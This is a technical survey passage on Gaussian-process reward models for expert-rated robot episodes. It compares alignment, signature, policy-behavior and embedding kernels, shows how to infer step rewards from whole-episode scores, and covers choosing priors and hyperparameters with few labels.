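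Averaging discards the order of events. If the recording contains only positions, an episode that moves a cup from the table to the rack visits the same states as its reversal, so the variance of the difference between their scores is exactly zero. The kernel therefore can't express the final-state judgment or the fixed order. Adding the time to each state allows the two scores to differ.

The model can express a penalty for forbidden contact, but learning it is almost impossible. Suppose two 200-step episodes are identical except for one step, in which the arm touches the glass in only one of them. With $\kappa=1$ for identical states and 0 between contact and no contact, their score difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/200=0.007$. With noise variance 0.1, the expert would have to rate 4,000 episodes with one contact step each to halve the variance of the contact state's score,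 even if the scores of all the other states were known.

### Alignment kernels

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two sequences, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, that contain similar events at different speeds. An alignment pairs every step of one sequence with at least one step of the other, without going back in time. DTW adds up the mismatches between paired steps and returns the smallest total over all alignments. The function $e^{-\mathrm{DTW}(\tau,\tau')}$ isn't a valid kernel because it isn't positive semidefinite.

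Three short recordings of gripper height, A = (0, 1), B = (0, 1, 1, 1) and C = (0, 2), show why. A and B differ only in how long the gripper hovers at height 1, so their warping distance is 0. The distance from A to C is 1. The distance from B to C is 3, because each of B's three hovering steps is one unit away from both heights in C. The corresponding similarities are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. With unit variances, a covariance of 1 means that A and B must have the same score and therefore the same covariance with C, but their covariances with C are 0.37 and 0.05.

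Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, repaired this by summing over all alignments instead of taking the best one. With $\mathcal A$ for the set of alignments of two sequences $x$ and $y$, the global alignment kernel is

$$k_{\mathrm{GA}}(x,y)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal A}\;\prod_{i=1}^{|\pi|}\kappa\big(x_{\pi_1(i)},y_{\pi_2(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi_1(i)$ and $\pi_2(i)$ are the steps that alignment $\pi$ puts in its $i$-th pair. Nobody has to list the alignments. A table with $M_{0,0}=1$ and zeros along the rest of its border gives the sum through

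$$M_{i,j}=\kappa(x_i,y_j)\,\big(M_{i-1,j-1}+M_{i-1,j}+M_{i,j-1}\big),$$

and its last entry is the kernel value. Two 200-step episodes need 40,000 entries, as many as dynamic time warping.

The proof of validity uses every stretched copy of each sequence that can be made by repeating steps. For each pair of copies of equal length, it multiplies the values of a state kernel $\chi$ across the steps, then sums these products over all pairs. The sum is a valid kernel if $\chi$ is, because products and sums of valid kernels are valid. Many pairs of copies correspond to the same alignment and differ only in how often they repeat a matched pair of steps. Grouping them gives each matched pair the factor $\chi+\chi^2+\chi^3+\dots=\chi/(1-\chi)$. This equals $\kappa$ when $\chi=\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, so the proof works if $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ is positive semidefinite.

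The 2006 paper reported that the Gaussian kernel met this condition in practice. *Fast Global Alignment Kernels* (Cuturi, 2011) gave a numerical counterexample and proposed replacing a Gaussian $g$ with $\kappa=g/(2-g)$, which always meets the condition. The condition is sufficient for the alignment kernel to be valid, but may not be necessary. According to *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020), nobody had yet proved or disproved that the alignment kernel is valid with a plain Gaussian.

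For the gripper recordings, with $g=e^{-(x-y)^2}$ and each episode's variance rescaled to 1, the corrected kernel gives mutually consistent correlations of 0.32 for A and B, 0.23 for A and C, and 0.01 for B and C. However, hovering makes B twice as long as A, which now removes most of their similarity. Cuturi concludes that the kernel works when neither sequence is more than twice as long as the other. A faster version considers only alignments that pair steps less than a fixed number of positions apart, so it gives zero similarity to sequences whose lengths differ by more than that number.

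The global alignment kernel assumes that the expert cares about everything that happens and the order it happens in, but not much about speed. It can express judgments about how an episode ends, whether a contact occurred, and the order of the steps. The kernel sums over alignments of two episodes, and every alignment pairs their final steps, so a mismatch there shrinks the whole sum. Every alignment must also pair a contact step with some step in the other episode, so a contact in only one episode shrinks the sum too. Alignments can't go back in time, so none can match both steps of rinse-then-rack with those of rack-then-rinse.

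This sensitivity slows learning. A similarity of 0.95 at each of 200 steps multiplies to 0.00004 along one alignment. Two successful episodes that take different routes to the rack can therefore be almost uncorrelated, so a rating of one hardly affects the prediction for the other. Cuturi and colleagues had this problem with recordings of spoken letters. They took the logarithm of the kernel, which can make it invalid, so they repaired the resulting matrix. Their error rate was 5.4%, compared with 11.5% for a kernel based on the single best alignment. Cuturi later proposed making the state similarity less strict, but this also reduces the effect of a forbidden contact.

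Amirahmadi, Geylan and colleagues (2025), in *A decoupled alignment kernel for peptide membrane permeability predictions*, changed the recursion so that state similarity affects only matches:

$$M_{i,j}=M_{i,j-1}+M_{i-1,j}+\kappa(x_i,y_j)\,M_{i-1,j-1}.$$

The kernel lets an alignment skip a mismatched step and is proven valid for any nonnegative, positive semidefinite $\kappa$. In a Gaussian-process classifier that predicts whether ring-shaped peptides cross cell membranes, it outperformed transformer-based models on every metric, including calibration. The tests included peptides of six, seven and ten units, far shorter than a robot episode.

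Skipping mismatched steps is the wrong assumption when the mismatch is a forbidden contact. If $\kappa$ is 0 between harmless and contact states, the global alignment kernel gives a correlation of 0 between a five-step episode of identical harmless states and a copy whose third step is a contact. The decoupled kernel gives 0.85, or 0.79 if the contact comes at the last step instead.

### Signature kernels

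Signature kernels compare the order of movements without aligning the episodes. They treat an episode as a path $x$ through a space with $d$ coordinates, and describe it by its signature, a sequence of integrals:

$$S_m(x)=\int_{t_1<\dots<t_m}dx(t_1)\otimes\dots\otimes dx(t_m),\qquad m=1,2,\dots$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every coordinate of one movement by every coordinate of the next, so $S_m$ is a list of $d^m$ numbers. Toth and Oberhauser (2019), in *Bayesian Learning from Sequential Data using Gaussian Processes with Signature Covariances*, used the kernel

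$$k(x,y)=\sum_{m=0}^{M}\sigma_m^2\,\langle S_m(x),S_m(y)\rangle,$$

where $S_0=1$ and the variances $\sigma_m^2$ set the weight of each level. With ten coordinates and four levels, the signature has 11,110 numbers in addition to $S_0$. A recursion computes the kernel without listing them, in time proportional to $(M+d)TT'$.

Suppose a path has two coordinates that start at 0. One jumps to 1 when the arm rinses the cup, and the other jumps to 1 when it racks the cup. Both orders give $S_1=(1,1)$. At the second level, the entry for "rinse, then rack" is 1 if the rinse comes first and 0 otherwise, and the entry for "rack, then rinse" is the reverse. The difference in score between the two orders therefore has prior variance $2\sigma_2^2$ if $M=2$. With $M=1$ it would be zero, so distinguishing them requires at least two levels.

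Toth and Oberhauser start every path at the origin, so $S_1$ equals the final state. Without a fixed starting point, the signature records only changes in position. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) likewise recommends adding a starting point to capture location and a time coordinate to capture duration.

A brief contact can disappear from the signature if the contact flag rises to 1 and falls back to 0 while the arm stands still, because the path retraces itself and the two movements cancel at every level. Adding a time coordinate prevents exact cancellation, but if time runs from 0 to 1, a contact lasting one step out of 200 changes the relevant second-level entry by only 0.005. Keeping the flag at 1 after the first contact solves the problem, because $S_1$ then contains a 1 for any episode with a contact. As with summary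 features, this works only if someone knows which contact the expert forbids.

The kernel models the score as a linear function of signature entries. With enough signature levels, such functions can approximate any continuous function of the path, which is why *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) uses a signature kernel to represent the costs of whole patient trajectories.

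Toth and Oberhauser ranked six Gaussian-process models on each of 16 time-series classification datasets, with 1 as the best rank. On datasets with fewer than 300 training sequences, the plain signature-kernel model had a mean rank of 2.2 for log-likelihood. Models that applied ordinary kernels to the outputs of two types of recurrent network, which read a sequence step by step, had mean ranks of 4.7 and 4.0. On larger datasets, a signature kernel combined with a recurrent network did best. The researchers attribute the plain model's advantage on small datasets to its few adjustable parameters. This is encouraging for a set of 50 rated episodes, although the labels in these datasets were classes, such as signs in sign language, rather than expert scores.

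*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) applies the signature kernel to robot recordings. It converts each camera image to a vector, appends the robot's state and action, and uses the kernel to compare the resulting paths. The paper uses these comparisons to select varied demonstrations for imitation learning, and on three of four real tasks the selected subset trained a better policy than the full dataset. But every demonstration was successful, so the experiments don't test whether the kernel separates good episodes from bad ones.

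*pySigLib* (2025) notes that earlier software for these kernels didn't scale to large sets of long series, and it provides faster code for CPUs and GPUs. *pathsig* (Nygaard, 2026) reports computing truncated signatures 10 to 30 times faster than other libraries.

### Comparing the policies behind the episodes

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, compared policies instead of episodes. Their Gaussian process predicts a policy's expected return $\eta(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of policy parameters. They proved that two policies with similar distributions over episodes have similar expected returns:

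$$|\eta(\theta_i)-\eta(\theta_j)|\le\sqrt2\,R_{\max}\,D(\theta_i,\theta_j),\qquad D(\theta_i,\theta_j)=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_i\Vert P_j)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_j\Vert P_i)}.$$

$P_i$ is the distribution of episodes under policy $i$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The behavior-based kernel is $k(\theta_i,\theta_j)=e^{-\alpha D(\theta_i,\theta_j)}$, where $\alpha$ sets its width.

Computing $D$ seems to require a model of the environment, but the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. Only the action probabilities remain:

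$$\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\theta_i)}{P(\tau\mid\theta_j)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_j}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Comparing two policies therefore requires a pass through the recorded steps of both. With only a few episodes, the sum of these log ratios can be negative by chance, which makes the estimated kernel exceed 1, an impossible value for a correlation. However, Wilson and colleagues found that estimation errors didn't harm their results.

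In their test on a simulated car that must climb a hill, a squared-exponential kernel on the 16 policy parameters treated many policies as unrelated although they produced nearly the same actions, so the search kept trying the same behavior. The behavior-based kernel avoided this repetition.

The kernel can't express any of the three judgments about individual episodes. If a policy racks the cup in one episode and drops it in the next, both episodes have the same input and receive the same score. The kernel also needs policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities, which rules out recordings of a human operating the robot. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) instead compares the actions that two policies choose in a fixed set of recorded states, which also works for deterministic policies. *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped* (2017) avoids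 collecting new episodes for every comparison by computing walking features in a simulator beforehand.

### Learned embeddings

A sequence encoder is a neural network that turns an episode of any length into a fixed-length vector $e(\tau)$, its embedding. The kernel is then $k(\tau,\tau')=k_0(e(\tau),e(\tau'))$, which is valid whenever $k_0$ is. It assumes that episodes with similar embeddings deserve similar scores. Whether it can express a judgment depends on what the encoder retains. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input has little reason to retain a contact that lasts for one step in 200, because omitting it barely increases the reconstruction error. (Training the encoder together with the kernel gives a deep kernel, which brings a risk of overfitting.)

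The table compares the families for episodes of $T$ steps. "Weakly" means that the judgment is expressible but has little effect on the kernel.

| Kernel | Work per pair | Final state | Forbidden contact | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary features | $q$ | If included | If included | If included |
| Visited states, without time | $T^2d$ | No | Weakly | No |
| Global alignment | $T^2d$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
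| Decoupled alignment | $T^2d$ | Weakly | Weakly | Yes |
| Signature, two or more levels | $T^2(M+d)$ | Yes | Weakly, unless the flag stays on | Yes |
| Policy behavior | $T$ action probabilities per policy | No | No | No |
| Sequence encoder | $q$, after one pass per episode | If retained | If retained | If retained |

Kernels can also be combined. For example, adding a kernel on the final state to a kernel on a contact flag gives a model in which each contributes separately to the score. With 50 labels, building in a known rule this way is safer than hoping a model with a general sequence kernel will learn it.

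Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested learned embeddings with real users. Each episode was a telephone dialogue in which their agent gave restaurant information, and the label was the caller's answer to whether they had found everything they were looking for. A recurrent encoder read each dialogue forward and backward and averaged its internal states into 64 numbers. The team trained the encoder to reconstruct 8,565 earlier dialogues, without success labels, and then kept it fixed.

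A Gaussian-process classifier with a squared-exponential kernel predicted success from the embedding. The probability of success was $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the posterior mean and variance of the underlying score. After the first 50 dialogues, which used a wider range, the system asked for a rating only when this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. Otherwise it used the classifier's prediction. The policy received 20 points for a success and lost one point per turn.

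A high variance pulls the probability toward 0.5, which triggers a question. With $\mu=2$, the probability is 98% if the variance is 0 but 74% if it is 9. Unlike expected information gain, the rule also favors asking about dialogues with $\mu$ near 0 and a low variance.

The team trained three policies on 850 dialogues each and asked for 454 ratings over the 2,550 dialogues, 82% fewer than asking after every dialogue. They compared the result with a system that learned from a user rating of every dialogue.

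| Training dialogues | Success with the Gaussian process | Success with every dialogue rated |
|---|---|---|
| 400–500 | 91.7% ± 1.6 | 90.7% ± 1.7 |
| 500–850 | 90.9% ± 0.9 | 87.1% ± 1.0 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and only the second difference is statistically significant. Su and colleagues think the Gaussian process did better despite having fewer labels because its noise model reduced the effect of careless ratings. Paid callers often forgot part of their task and reported success anyway.

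The reward model was much worse at detecting failures. In the 2,096 dialogues it scored without querying the user, it detected only 52% of the 204 that users had rated as failures. It must have given each of the 98 or so it missed at least an 85% chance of success, because it didn't query the user about them. These probabilities weren't too high on average, since users also rated 95% of the dialogues it scored as successes as successful. Su and colleagues attribute the misses to the rarity of failures. The embedding probably contributed too. In their plot of the embeddings, failed dialogues of more than 15 turns lay close together, but other failures were scattered among the successes, where a squared-exponential kernel gives them nearly the same score as their neighbors. The policy received the 20-point success reward for each missed failure.

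## Inferring step rewards from whole-episode scores

A model with a kernel on whole episodes predicts one score per episode, but most policy-learning algorithms need a reward at every step. If the algorithm receives only a single score at the end of a 200-step episode, it has to infer how much each step contributed. A Gaussian process can estimate these contributions from the expert's ratings if each rating is the sum of the episode's step rewards plus noise.

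Write $z_t=(s_t,a_t)$ for the state and action at step $t$, and let

$$y=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(z_t)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_n^2).$$

The step reward $r$ has a Gaussian-process prior with mean zero and kernel $\kappa$. Sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the returns of episodes form a Gaussian process too. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their terms, which gives the episode kernel

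$$k(\tau,\tau')=\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_{t}r(z_t),\sum_{t'}r(z'_{t'})\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T'}\kappa(z_t,z'_{t'}).$$

This is the visited-states kernel without the division by $TT'$.

The covariance between the reward of one step $z$ and the return of rated episode $i$ needs only a single sum, $c_i(z)=\sum_t\kappa(z,z_{i,t})$. Let $\mathbf c(z)$ be the column of these values for all rated episodes. Conditioning on the ratings works as before and gives the posterior over step rewards:

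$$\mathbb E[r(z)\mid D]=\mathbf c(z)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(r(z),r(z')\mid D\big)=\kappa(z,z')-\mathbf c(z)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf c(z').$$

The matrix $K$ has one row per rated episode, so 50 ratings give a 50 × 50 matrix however long the episodes are.

The prior variance of a step reward needs care because it adds up over the episode. If each step reward has variance 1, the return of a 200-step episode has a standard deviation of about 14 when the steps are unrelated and 200 when they are identical, both too large for ratings from 0 to 10.

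### Two kinds of step

Suppose there are only two kinds of step, A and B, with independent rewards $a$ and $b$. Both have prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the label noise is negligible. The expert gives the episode AB a score of 1.

The return of AB has prior variance $k(AB,AB)=2$, and its covariance with either step reward is 1. The posterior mean of each reward is therefore $1/2\times1=0.5$, and the variance is $1-1/2=0.5$. The posterior covariance between $a$ and $b$ is $0-1/2=-0.5$, so their correlation is −1. The observed return fixes the sum of the two rewards at 1 but leaves each reward uncertain.

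The table shows the model's predictions for other episodes at this point. The last column is the variance computed without the covariance between $a$ and $b$.

| Episode | Mean return | Variance | Variance without the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ABAB | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AAB | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| AA | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Rating ABAB would add nothing, since its return is already certain to be 2. Rating AA would determine both $a$ and $b$. For example, if the expert gives it a 2, then $a=1$ and $b=0$. If the labels were noisy, rating ABAB would make the estimate of $a+b$ more precise, but $a-b$ would keep its prior variance of 2 no matter how many times ABAB was rated.

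Total scores can therefore be well determined while the step rewards are not, and only the joint covariance shows the difference. This matters when a policy should avoid uncertain rewards. Subtracting one standard deviation (0.71) from each step reward gives AB a return of −0.41, although the posterior fixes AB's return at exactly 1. A safer method is to draw complete reward functions from the joint posterior. Every draw satisfies $a+b=1$, and the draws give different returns only for episodes with unequal numbers of A and B.

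*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) also uses episode totals and visit counts, but estimates step rewards by least squares. If AB is the only labeled episode, plain least squares has one equation for two unknowns, so it can't determine how to split the total between A and B. The Gaussian process has the same equation, but its prior makes the split even.

A kernel that treats A and B as similar makes the split look more certain. With a prior correlation of 0.9, the posterior means are still 0.5, but the variance of each reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the truth is $a=1$ and $b=0$, both estimates are wrong by more than two standard deviations.

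### Learning from totals in other fields

Statisticians often have totals or averages and want the values behind them. Smith, Lawrence and Álvarez (2018), in *Gaussian Process Regression for Binned Data*, give the example of predicting a child's height at 38 months from average heights for the ages 24 to 36 months and 36 to 48 months. Using only the 36 to 48 month average ignores the neighboring range, and interpolating between the midpoints gives a curve that doesn't match the averages. They put a Gaussian process on height as a function of age and integrate its kernel twice to get the covariance between two ranges. For irregular regions, they replace the integral with a double sum over sampled points. This sum is the episode kernel up to a scale factor. *Mapping Interstellar Dust with Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses the same construction to infer dust density at a point from noisy integrals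 of that density.

Smith and colleagues also show how to constrain the hidden function to be non-negative. The posterior is then no longer Gaussian, so they approximate it. In the AB example, this constraint would keep both rewards between 0 and 1 and cut their variance from 0.5 to 0.08. It is justified if the expert awards points but never deducts them.

The most thorough test is in *Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes* (Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues, 2018). Each training example is a "bag" of inputs with a single count, and the task is to recover the rate for each input. In a simulation with known rates, they trained on 100 to 350 bags of about 150 inputs each, similar in size to a robot episode. Their Gaussian-process models recovered the rates better than a neural network and the other baselines. With 600 bags, accuracy stayed stable as the bags grew.

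The uncertainty estimates were less reliable. Rates can't be negative, so the team tried both squaring the Gaussian-process output and exponentiating it. The squared version was well calibrated. The exponential version predicted about as well, but it was poorly calibrated because its approximation to the posterior was looser. Ratings with Gaussian noise don't need this approximation.

Law and colleagues then mapped malaria in one country, using case counts from 957 districts to estimate incidence in about a million one-kilometer grid cells. The squared version consistently predicted more malaria along rivers, a known risk factor, even though the counts covered whole districts. There were no counts for individual cells, so the team could only test predictions of district totals. They warn that a model can predict these totals well from location alone and still be wrong about individual cells.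 Similarly, accurate predictions for held-out episodes confirm a reward model's totals but not its step rewards. Checking the step rewards would require the expert to rate some short clips.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to train agents from comparisons of whole episodes. The agent starts without knowing the rewards or how its actions change the state. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

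1. Draw two random samples from the posterior, each containing a complete set of step rewards and a complete set of transition probabilities.
2. Compute the best policy for each sample.
3. Run one episode with each policy and ask which episode is better.
4. Update both posteriors.

In the AB example, one draw might have $a=1.2$ and $b=-0.2$. The best policy under that draw takes as many A steps as possible, and the resulting episodes help determine how to divide the credit between A and B. Someone with a fixed archive can't run new episodes, but can look for an AA episode among the unrated ones.

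Novoseller and colleagues compared three models of the step reward. Bayesian linear regression treats a preference as a noisy measurement of the difference between two returns. The Gaussian-process preference model passes the difference in returns through a logistic function and uses a Laplace approximation, much as Chu and Ghahramani did for single items. Gaussian-process regression uses the formulas above. Because the totals are unknown, it labels the preferred episode +½ and the other −½.

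These substitute labels can distort the inferred rewards. If the true rewards are $a=1$ and $b=0$, the expert prefers AA to AB. The labels then imply $2a=0.5$ and $a+b=-0.5$, so $a=0.25$ and $b=-0.75$. Both rewards are too low by 0.75. This doesn't change the ranking if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it can reverse it. For example, ABAB gets a return of −1 and AB gets −0.5, while their true returns are 2 and 1.

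The experiments used three simulated tasks, and a program produced noisy preferences from the true returns:

- **RiverSwim:** six states and two actions, with a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that is hard to reach.
- **Random environments:** ten states and five actions, with randomly generated rewards and transitions.
- **Mountain Car:** an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with position and velocity each divided into ten intervals.

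Across 100 runs per setting, the algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with a version that received the true reward at every step. The choice of reward model made little difference, though the Gaussian processes often did best. On RiverSwim, most of the models did better with slightly noisy preferences than with nearly noiseless ones, which made it harder to get away from the small reward.

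These experiments barely test sharing information between similar steps, which is the main reason to use a Gaussian process here. On RiverSwim and the random environments, the researchers set the length scale to zero, so each state-action pair had an independent prior. In the main comparison, only the regression model on Mountain Car had a positive length scale, of two grid cells for position and velocity. Every step of Mountain Car has a true reward of −1, so a prior that assigns similar rewards to neighboring steps was bound to suit it.

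Novoseller and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. With high probability, regret grows at an asymptotic rate of $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps. The proof covers only the linear model and assumes that the probability of a preference is linear in the difference between returns. It also requires a wider posterior than the one used in the experiments, where the wider one caused too much exploration.

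Other work starts from exact returns rather than preferences. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* (2019) used a Gaussian process to infer step rewards from delayed ones in a grid world and eight Atari games. In seven of these nine environments, the resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on the true step rewards. In *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, Xiao and Yu (2026) fit a Gaussian process to episode returns and report faster learning and better policies on several simulated locomotion tasks. They also show that the usual method, which fits step rewards by minimizing squared error in the return, is a special case of theirs with a degenerate kernel and no label noise.

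### When the score is not a sum

Experts may not score an episode by adding up step rewards. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe both psychological and rational reasons for this. One psychological reason is the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending. A rational reason is that the expert may care about something the recorded state leaves out, such as whether the arm has already rinsed the cup.

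The posterior variance does not show when the assumption fails. Suppose an expert who judges only the ending gives AB a 1 and BA a 0. Both episodes contain the same steps, so the model treats the ratings as two noisy measurements of $a+b$. With noise variance 0.1, it predicts 0.49 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Each rating is more than two standard deviations from this prediction, yet the variance is about half what it was after one rating.

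Researchers accept this risk because learning without assuming any structure is hard. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) calls the sum a common structural assumption and points out that, without one, an agent might have to try every possible episode, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with length.

A richer state description can often make the episode score additive again. Each judgment below becomes a sum over steps once the state includes the right piece of history.

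| What the expert judges | Addition to the state | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| The ending | Whether this is the last step | Nonzero only at the last step |
| The worst moment, such as the closest approach to a wine glass | The smallest distance so far | A penalty whenever that distance shrinks |
| Any forbidden contact | Whether a contact has already happened | A penalty at the first contact |
| The order of rinsing and racking | Whether the arm has rinsed the cup | Points for racking only after rinsing |

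Early and colleagues learned the missing history instead of specifying it. Their recurrent network updates a hidden state at every step and predicts a reward from that state and the current step. The sum of these rewards has to match the episode's score. In one of their five tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the recorded state contains only its position. A network that scored each step independently had a mean squared error of 7.76 on the returns, against 0.39 for their best model.

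The policy needs the hidden state too. Agents that received the true rewards without it performed poorly because they couldn't tell whether they had the key. All the labels came from programs rather than people, and the networks don't produce a posterior.

A non-additive score can also be divided exactly among the steps. If $U_t$ is the score of the episode up to step $t$, the differences $U_t-U_{t-1}$ add up to the final score minus $U_0$. *Turns Matter* (2026) uses this method for models that respond to streaming video. It scores each episode with the first $t$ responses kept and silence after that, and the division is exact even for penalties that depend on ratios. An episode-level Gaussian process could supply such scores for a robot, but it would have to predict them for unfinished episodes when the expert has rated only complete ones.

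Early and colleagues' results suggest that these predictions can be poor. They trained a recurrent network to predict only the final score, then estimated step rewards from the differences between its outputs at successive steps. On the key task, this network predicted returns slightly better than their best model (an error of 0.36), but its error on step rewards was 0.010, compared with 0.001 for that model and 0.011 for the network that ignored history. These differences also depend on earlier steps, so the policy may again need a richer state. *RUDDER* (2018) redistributes delayed rewards so that no expected reward remains for later steps, and proves that such a redistribution generally can't depend on the current state and action alone.

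If only part of the score is a sum, the model can include a separate term for the rest:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_t r(z_t)+g(\tau).$$

When $r$ and $g$ have independent priors, the kernel is the double sum plus a non-additive episode kernel for $g$. The model can then attribute the difference between the ratings of AB and BA to $g$ instead of to noise. During policy training, the predicted $g(\tau)$ can serve as an extra reward at the last step. The disadvantage is that 50 ratings now have to determine two functions.

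Episode length causes a simpler problem. A sum gives ABAB twice the score of AB, but an expert rating episodes from 0 to 10 may give both the same score. Dividing the sum by the episode's length fixes this and keeps the posterior exact, because an average is still a linear function of the step rewards. *Exposure-averaged Gaussian Processes for Combining Overlapping Datasets* (2026) makes the same change for measurements averaged over time. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that an agent can't earn more by taking extra steps. It then runs eight episodes for each goal, compares their overall rewards and gives every step of an episode the same credit. This requires fresh episodes from the current policy, which a fixed archive can't provide.

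## Choosing the prior when labels are few

With 20 ratings and 100,000 episodes, most episodes lie far from any rated episode, and their scores come mainly from the prior. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel has four settings: the prior mean $m$, the signal variance $s^2$, the length scale $\ell$ and the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. The table gives posterior means and standard deviations for two unrated episodes when one setting at a time is changed in the earlier cup example, where the expert gave +1 to an episode at distance 0 and −1 to an episode at distance 2, in units of 10 cm.

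| Settings | Score at distance 3 | Score at distance 6 |
|---|---|---|
| $m=0$, $s^2=1$, $\ell=1$, $\sigma_n^2=0.1$ | −0.62 ± 0.81 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
| Prior mean −1 | −1.12 ± 0.81 | −1.00 ± 1.00 |
| Signal variance 4 | −0.67 ± 1.60 | 0.00 ± 2.00 |
| Length scale 2 | −1.13 ± 0.51 | −0.25 ± 0.99 |
| Noise variance 1 | −0.32 ± 0.90 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |

A larger signal variance increases the uncertainty but barely changes the means. A longer length scale lets each rating influence predictions farther away, and here it extends the downward trend below any rating the expert gave. Assuming more noise weakens the effect of every rating.

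The prior mean matters most for unfamiliar behavior. With a nonzero mean, the posterior mean is

$$\mu(x_*)=m+\mathbf k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-m\mathbf 1),$$

and far from all ratings only $m$ is left. Many users subtract the average rating from the labels and then set $m=0$, which gives unfamiliar episodes the average rating. If the expert rated 20 mostly competent episodes and their average was 7 out of 10, an episode in which the arm throws the cup across the room gets a 7. That is a fair guess only if unfamiliar episodes are about as good as the rated ones. If most of them are failures, a prior mean of 2 is safer and has little effect close to the ratings.

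### The marginal likelihood

The usual way to choose the settings is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed ratings with the reward function integrated out. With $A=K+\sigma_n^2I$ and $\theta$ for all the settings, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf y\mid\theta)=-\tfrac12(\mathbf y-m\mathbf 1)^\top A^{-1}(\mathbf y-m\mathbf 1)-\tfrac12\log|A|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi .$$

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls the first term data fit and the second a complexity penalty. The penalty is large when the prior spreads its probability over many patterns of ratings, as it does with a short length scale. In the cup example, the shorter length scale still scores higher overall. Doubling it improves the complexity term from −0.09 to +0.09 but worsens the fit term from −1.04 to −2.03, because a smooth function rarely falls from +1 to −1 over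 that distance.

If the prior mean is zero and the noise is a fixed fraction of the signal variance, the best signal variance has a closed form, which Mutoh and Heo (2025), in *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference*, use for nearly noise-free data:

$$\hat s^2=\frac1n\,\mathbf y^\top C^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad C=A/s^2 .$$

A surprising rating can widen the uncertainty by raising the estimated variance $\hat s^2$. With ratings of +1 and −1, $\hat s^2$ is 1.04. If the second rating is +5 instead, $\hat s^2$ is 11.4, and the standard deviation at distance 1 rises from 0.65 to 2.15. However, two ratings are far too few to estimate a variance well.

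### Two explanations of ten ratings

Suppose an expert has rated ten episodes. In five, the cup ended 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm from its slot, and in the other five it ended on the floor 80 to 84 cm away. After standardization, the near episodes have ratings of 1.3, −0.4, 0.6, 1.6 and −0.1, and the far ones have the same ratings with opposite signs. With $m=0$ and $s^2=1$, two very different combinations of length scale and noise fit almost equally well.

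| | Short length scale, low noise | Long length scale, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Length scale | 1 mm | 20 cm |
| Noise variance | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −14.0 | −14.1 |
| Unrated episode, cup at 2.5 cm | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.52 ± 0.36 |
| Copy of the episode rated 1.6 | 1.52 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.36 |

Either the expert is consistent and the score changes from one millimeter to the next (a short length scale), or the expert is erratic and the score depends only on the general area (a long length scale). If the two explanations are equally probable, picking one gives intervals that are too narrow. With the long length scale, the 90% interval for the cup at 2.5 cm is −0.07 to 1.12, but it has only a 65% chance of containing the true score. With the short length scale, the intervals are too narrow for copies of rated episodes, and the 90% interval for the last row has a 47% chance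 of containing the true score.

Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, expect two such peaks whenever the data set is small or medium-sized. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) describes ridges along which different hyperparameter settings have nearly the same marginal likelihood. These ridges may remain as data accumulates, so more labels may help less than one would hope.

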